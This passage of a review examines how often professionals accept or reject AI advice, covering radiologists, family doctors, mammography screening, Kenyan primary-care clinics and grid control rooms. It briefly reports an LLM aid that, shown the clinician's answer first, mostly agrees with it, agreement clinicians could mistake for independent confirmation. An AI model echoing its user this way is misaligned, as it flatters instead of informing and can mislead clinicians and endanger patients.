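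The cadets may have accepted wrong advice less often partly because they were better at the task. The public got 52 percent of the practice answers right, which is close to guessing because there were only two possible answers, and someone who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers controlled for practice scores, but five practice aircraft give only a rough measure of ability. The groups also did the task three years apart, and chatbots came into everyday use in between. Attitudes to AI did not predict who accepted wrong advice, which fits the weak link between trust and acceptance in other studies.

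The figures for rejecting right advice are probably misleading. The paper says it analysed cases where the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals suggest that it included all the easier rounds with AI advice. About 44 percent of the cadets' 1,180 easier rounds had AI advice. That is roughly 519 rounds, almost exactly the 516 in the table. About half of that advice would have been right, so 229 rejections would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine in ten pieces of right advice. More likely, many cadets had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

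The same correction would roughly double the rates of accepting wrong advice. A separate analysis of rounds with wrong advice supports this, with predicted acceptance rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. The cadets still accepted wrong advice less often, but the experiment can't show whether they were also less willing to accept correct advice.

Rejecting correct advice can be just as deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. The cadets faced no such pressure and received a small amount of course credit for completing the survey, whatever their answers.

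### Clinicians' responses to explanations

*AI Consilium* (2026) describes an earlier trial by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not solve this. Newer studies test written explanations from language models, which clinicians can read as an argument.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) recruited 101 American radiologists, who averaged nearly 14 years of medical experience, for *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each diagnosed 20 patients from scans and short descriptions. One group worked without AI, and the other three received GPT-4's advice in different forms.

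| Form of advice | AI's diagnoses that were right | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses, with reasons | 65% (first on the list) | 63–80% (first on the list) |
| Diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, 12.2 percentage points above those without AI and 7.2 points above those who saw little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the AI's errors. But radiologists adopted wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it.

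Some of the gain probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. The advantage remained after controlling for whether the advice was correct, but it was not statistically significant among cases where the AI was right in every format or wrong in every format. The rates for wrong diagnoses are based on only four to seven cases per format, and these were not all the same cases across formats.

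These radiologists often chose the wrong diagnosis at the top of the list, even though giving operators several options is supposed to keep them thinking. A ranked list still contains a recommendation, so this result is only weak evidence about tools that present options without ranking them.

A doctor can make the same wrong diagnosis as an AI without being influenced by it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) accounted for this by generating AI suggestions in every consultation but hiding them in some. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 56 percent of consultations where the suggestion was visible and 39 percent where it was hidden, after statistical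 adjustment.

The best estimate of the harm from showing a wrong suggestion is therefore 17 percentage points, although the difference was not statistically significant (p = .09). Even without seeing the AI's suggestion, doctors often made the same mistake, perhaps because the same symptoms misled both. Seeing suggestions also helped doctors, who included a correct diagnosis among their top three in 75 percent of consultations with the AI and 62 percent without it.

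Citations seem to persuade doctors whether or not the advice is right. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors working in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. The doctors then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 71 to 83 percent.

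| | At least one source judged supportive | No source judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted right advice after a wrong first answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Gave up a right first answer after wrong advice | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Students responded to an aid's displayed confidence in much the same way, accepting more proposals, both right and wrong, when that confidence was high. Relying on sources was reasonable here, because the AI was right 93 percent of the time when most of the doctors who rated an answer found at least one supportive source, compared with 66 percent otherwise. But a relevant-looking source can accompany a wrong answer.

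The doctors' decisions may also have influenced their judgements. A doctor already inclined to change their answer could have read the sources more generously, despite instructions to judge support separately from correctness. Randomly adding or removing sources would help show whether they cause doctors to change their answers.

Some aids built on language models may agree with clinicians too readily. *From Tool to Teammate* compared an AI that answered before the clinician with one that answered after. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's answer included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 3 percent of the time when the AI answered first and 48 percent when it answered second. A clinician could easily mistake this agreement for independent confirmation. Making operators decide first, which is meant to keep them thinking, may therefore work badly if the aid is given their decision.

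*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found that 11 of 57 studies reported trust that matched the AI's competence. Three of those 11 still found problems such as over-reliance, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short. Busy clinics are likely to be short of time more often than laboratories are.

### What clinicians do with alerts at work

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports how radiologists responded to an AI during routine breast screening at 12 German sites. The radiologists first read each examination without an alert. If they found nothing suspicious but the AI rated the images highly suspicious, the software marked the area and prompted them to reconsider. Accepting the alert meant changing a decision they had already made,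 so the acceptance rate is a switch ratio measured in real work.

The AI group had 260,739 women. Radiologists saw alerts in 2,233 of their examinations and accepted 1,077 (48 percent). The accepted alerts led to further tests for 541 women and 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with 5.7 in the control group, without a rise in recalls. These rates are adjusted because radiologists chose when to use the AI.

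It is harder to tell whether radiologists were right to refuse the other 1,156 alerts. Many refusals were probably right, since fewer than one in five accepted alerts led to a cancer diagnosis. But a woman whose alert is refused usually has no further tests unless another radiologist recalls her, so a missed cancer may not be found for years.

The AI also tagged 154,891 examinations in this group as normal. Radiologists still discussed 8,032 of them (5 percent) as possibly suspicious, and 20 of the women whose examinations they discussed had cancer. This suggests that the normal tag did not stop radiologists from looking, but it is weak evidence of their vigilance because two radiologists read each examination, and for more than half of the women in the AI group only one of them used the AI.

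Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, provides field evidence on decision aids built on language models. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes during a visit. It shows green for no concern, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert but can then keep their plan.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians who saw an AI decision support tool's alerts with colleagues for whom the tool ran unseen, across 39,849 visits. At first, 35 to 40 percent of visits in both groups ended with a serious concern unresolved, so showing the alerts had made little difference.

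Penda then made the tool faster, appointed colleagues as coaches and showed clinicians how their rates compared with their peers'. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20 percent among clinicians who had the tool and stayed at 40 percent among the others. In the first month, clinicians with the tool made 4 percent fewer treatment errors than the others, a difference that could have been due to chance. In the following weeks, they made 13 percent fewer.

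Some clinicians ignored alerts for a reason unrelated to their confidence in the AI. They wrote their notes after sending the patient to collect medicine, so the advice came too late. Researchers would not have found this problem with a trust questionnaire or solved it with a better explanation.

Rewarding clinicians for clearing red alerts is risky because it encourages them to clear alerts even when the AI is wrong. But the alerts in this study were informative. Independent doctors found treatment errors in 68 percent of visits that ended with a red alert about treatment, compared with 34 percent of those that ended with a green one. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis, but the doctors who rated the visits did not know which clinicians had the tool.

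Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested the tool in a randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics, without extra incentives to follow it (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). They analysed 9,347 patients and 103 clinicians. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the control group, and the adjusted difference was not significant. But notes were better in the AI group and more often recorded an appropriate treatment plan.

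Experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts, which makes this one of the few studies to record both the quality of the advice and what professionals did with it.

| Quality of the advice | Alerts | Clinician's response | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 918 | Followed it fully | 195 |
| Neutral | 40 | Followed it partly | 573 |
| Somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 42 | Did not follow it | 232 |

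Clinicians failed to fully follow at least 723 good recommendations, even if all 195 that they did follow fully were good. They did not follow 232 at all, and at least 150 of those were good, because only 82 of all the recommendations were neutral or worse. They can have accepted at most 42 bad ones. Accepting too little was therefore the more common error, though accepting one dangerous recommendation could do more harm than missing many improvements.

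The experts considered the clinician's response justified in only 284 cases. They may have been too strict in some of the others, because a clinician might sensibly follow part of the advice if it calls for three tests and the patient can afford only one.

Students in the vehicle experiments accepted around 90 percent of correct proposals, while the Kenyan clinicians fully followed at most 21 percent of good ones. The comparison is rough, because the students had not yet committed to an answer, whereas the clinicians received a red alert marking something they had already written as wrong. Even so, the gap is a strong reason not to use laboratory acceptance rates to predict acceptance in a busy clinic.

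### Power grids and railways

Comparable data for control rooms do not seem to be public. TenneT, the Dutch transmission system operator, uses GridOptions, but the published work on how its operators use the tool consists of observation and design studies. Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, observed operators in TenneT's control room, explored scenarios with GridOptions and asked experts to comment on a proposed interface. Viebahn, Niforatos and Koster, in *Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support*, propose ways for operators and AI to work together over different timescales. Neither project was designed to measure how often operators adopt the tool's suggestions.

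Koster's account of grid operators' work suggests why counts of accepted and rejected suggestions would need careful interpretation. Operators try to prevent congestion, which occurs when the grid cannot carry all the available power. They plan a day ahead, adjust the plan during the day and deal with remaining problems as they arise. Forecasts are often wrong, which leaves less time to find a good solution. An operator could accept a suggestion in the morning and abandon it in the afternoon because the wind had changed. A count based only on the final switching action would wrongly treat this as a rejection.

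Since GridOptions offers several actions at once, TenneT could record whether the operator chose any of them, which one, and whether they altered it.

Evidence on railways is even thinner. *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms* (Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta, 2025) examined 25 recent studies in depth, two of them on railways. Sobrie and Verschelde gave users personalised explanations and comparisons with their peers, then interviewed them about trust and understanding. Wood and colleagues involved users in system design. The review gives no acceptance rates for either study.

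Mancuso and colleagues found that only 11 of the 25 studies they reviewed across all fields involved users in testing, and that researchers seldom measured trust rigorously. Their review probably missed relevant work, since it includes just one study of air traffic control, a field with many more. There may be other railway studies too, but designers currently have little evidence on how often signallers or dispatchers accept an AI's proposals.

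Control centres could collect much of the missing evidence from their own logs, without running an experiment. Deciding which proposals were right takes more work, but experts could review a sample, as they did in the Kenyan trial. Ideally, they would rate each proposal before learning how the operator responded, so that the operator's decision does not influence their rating.
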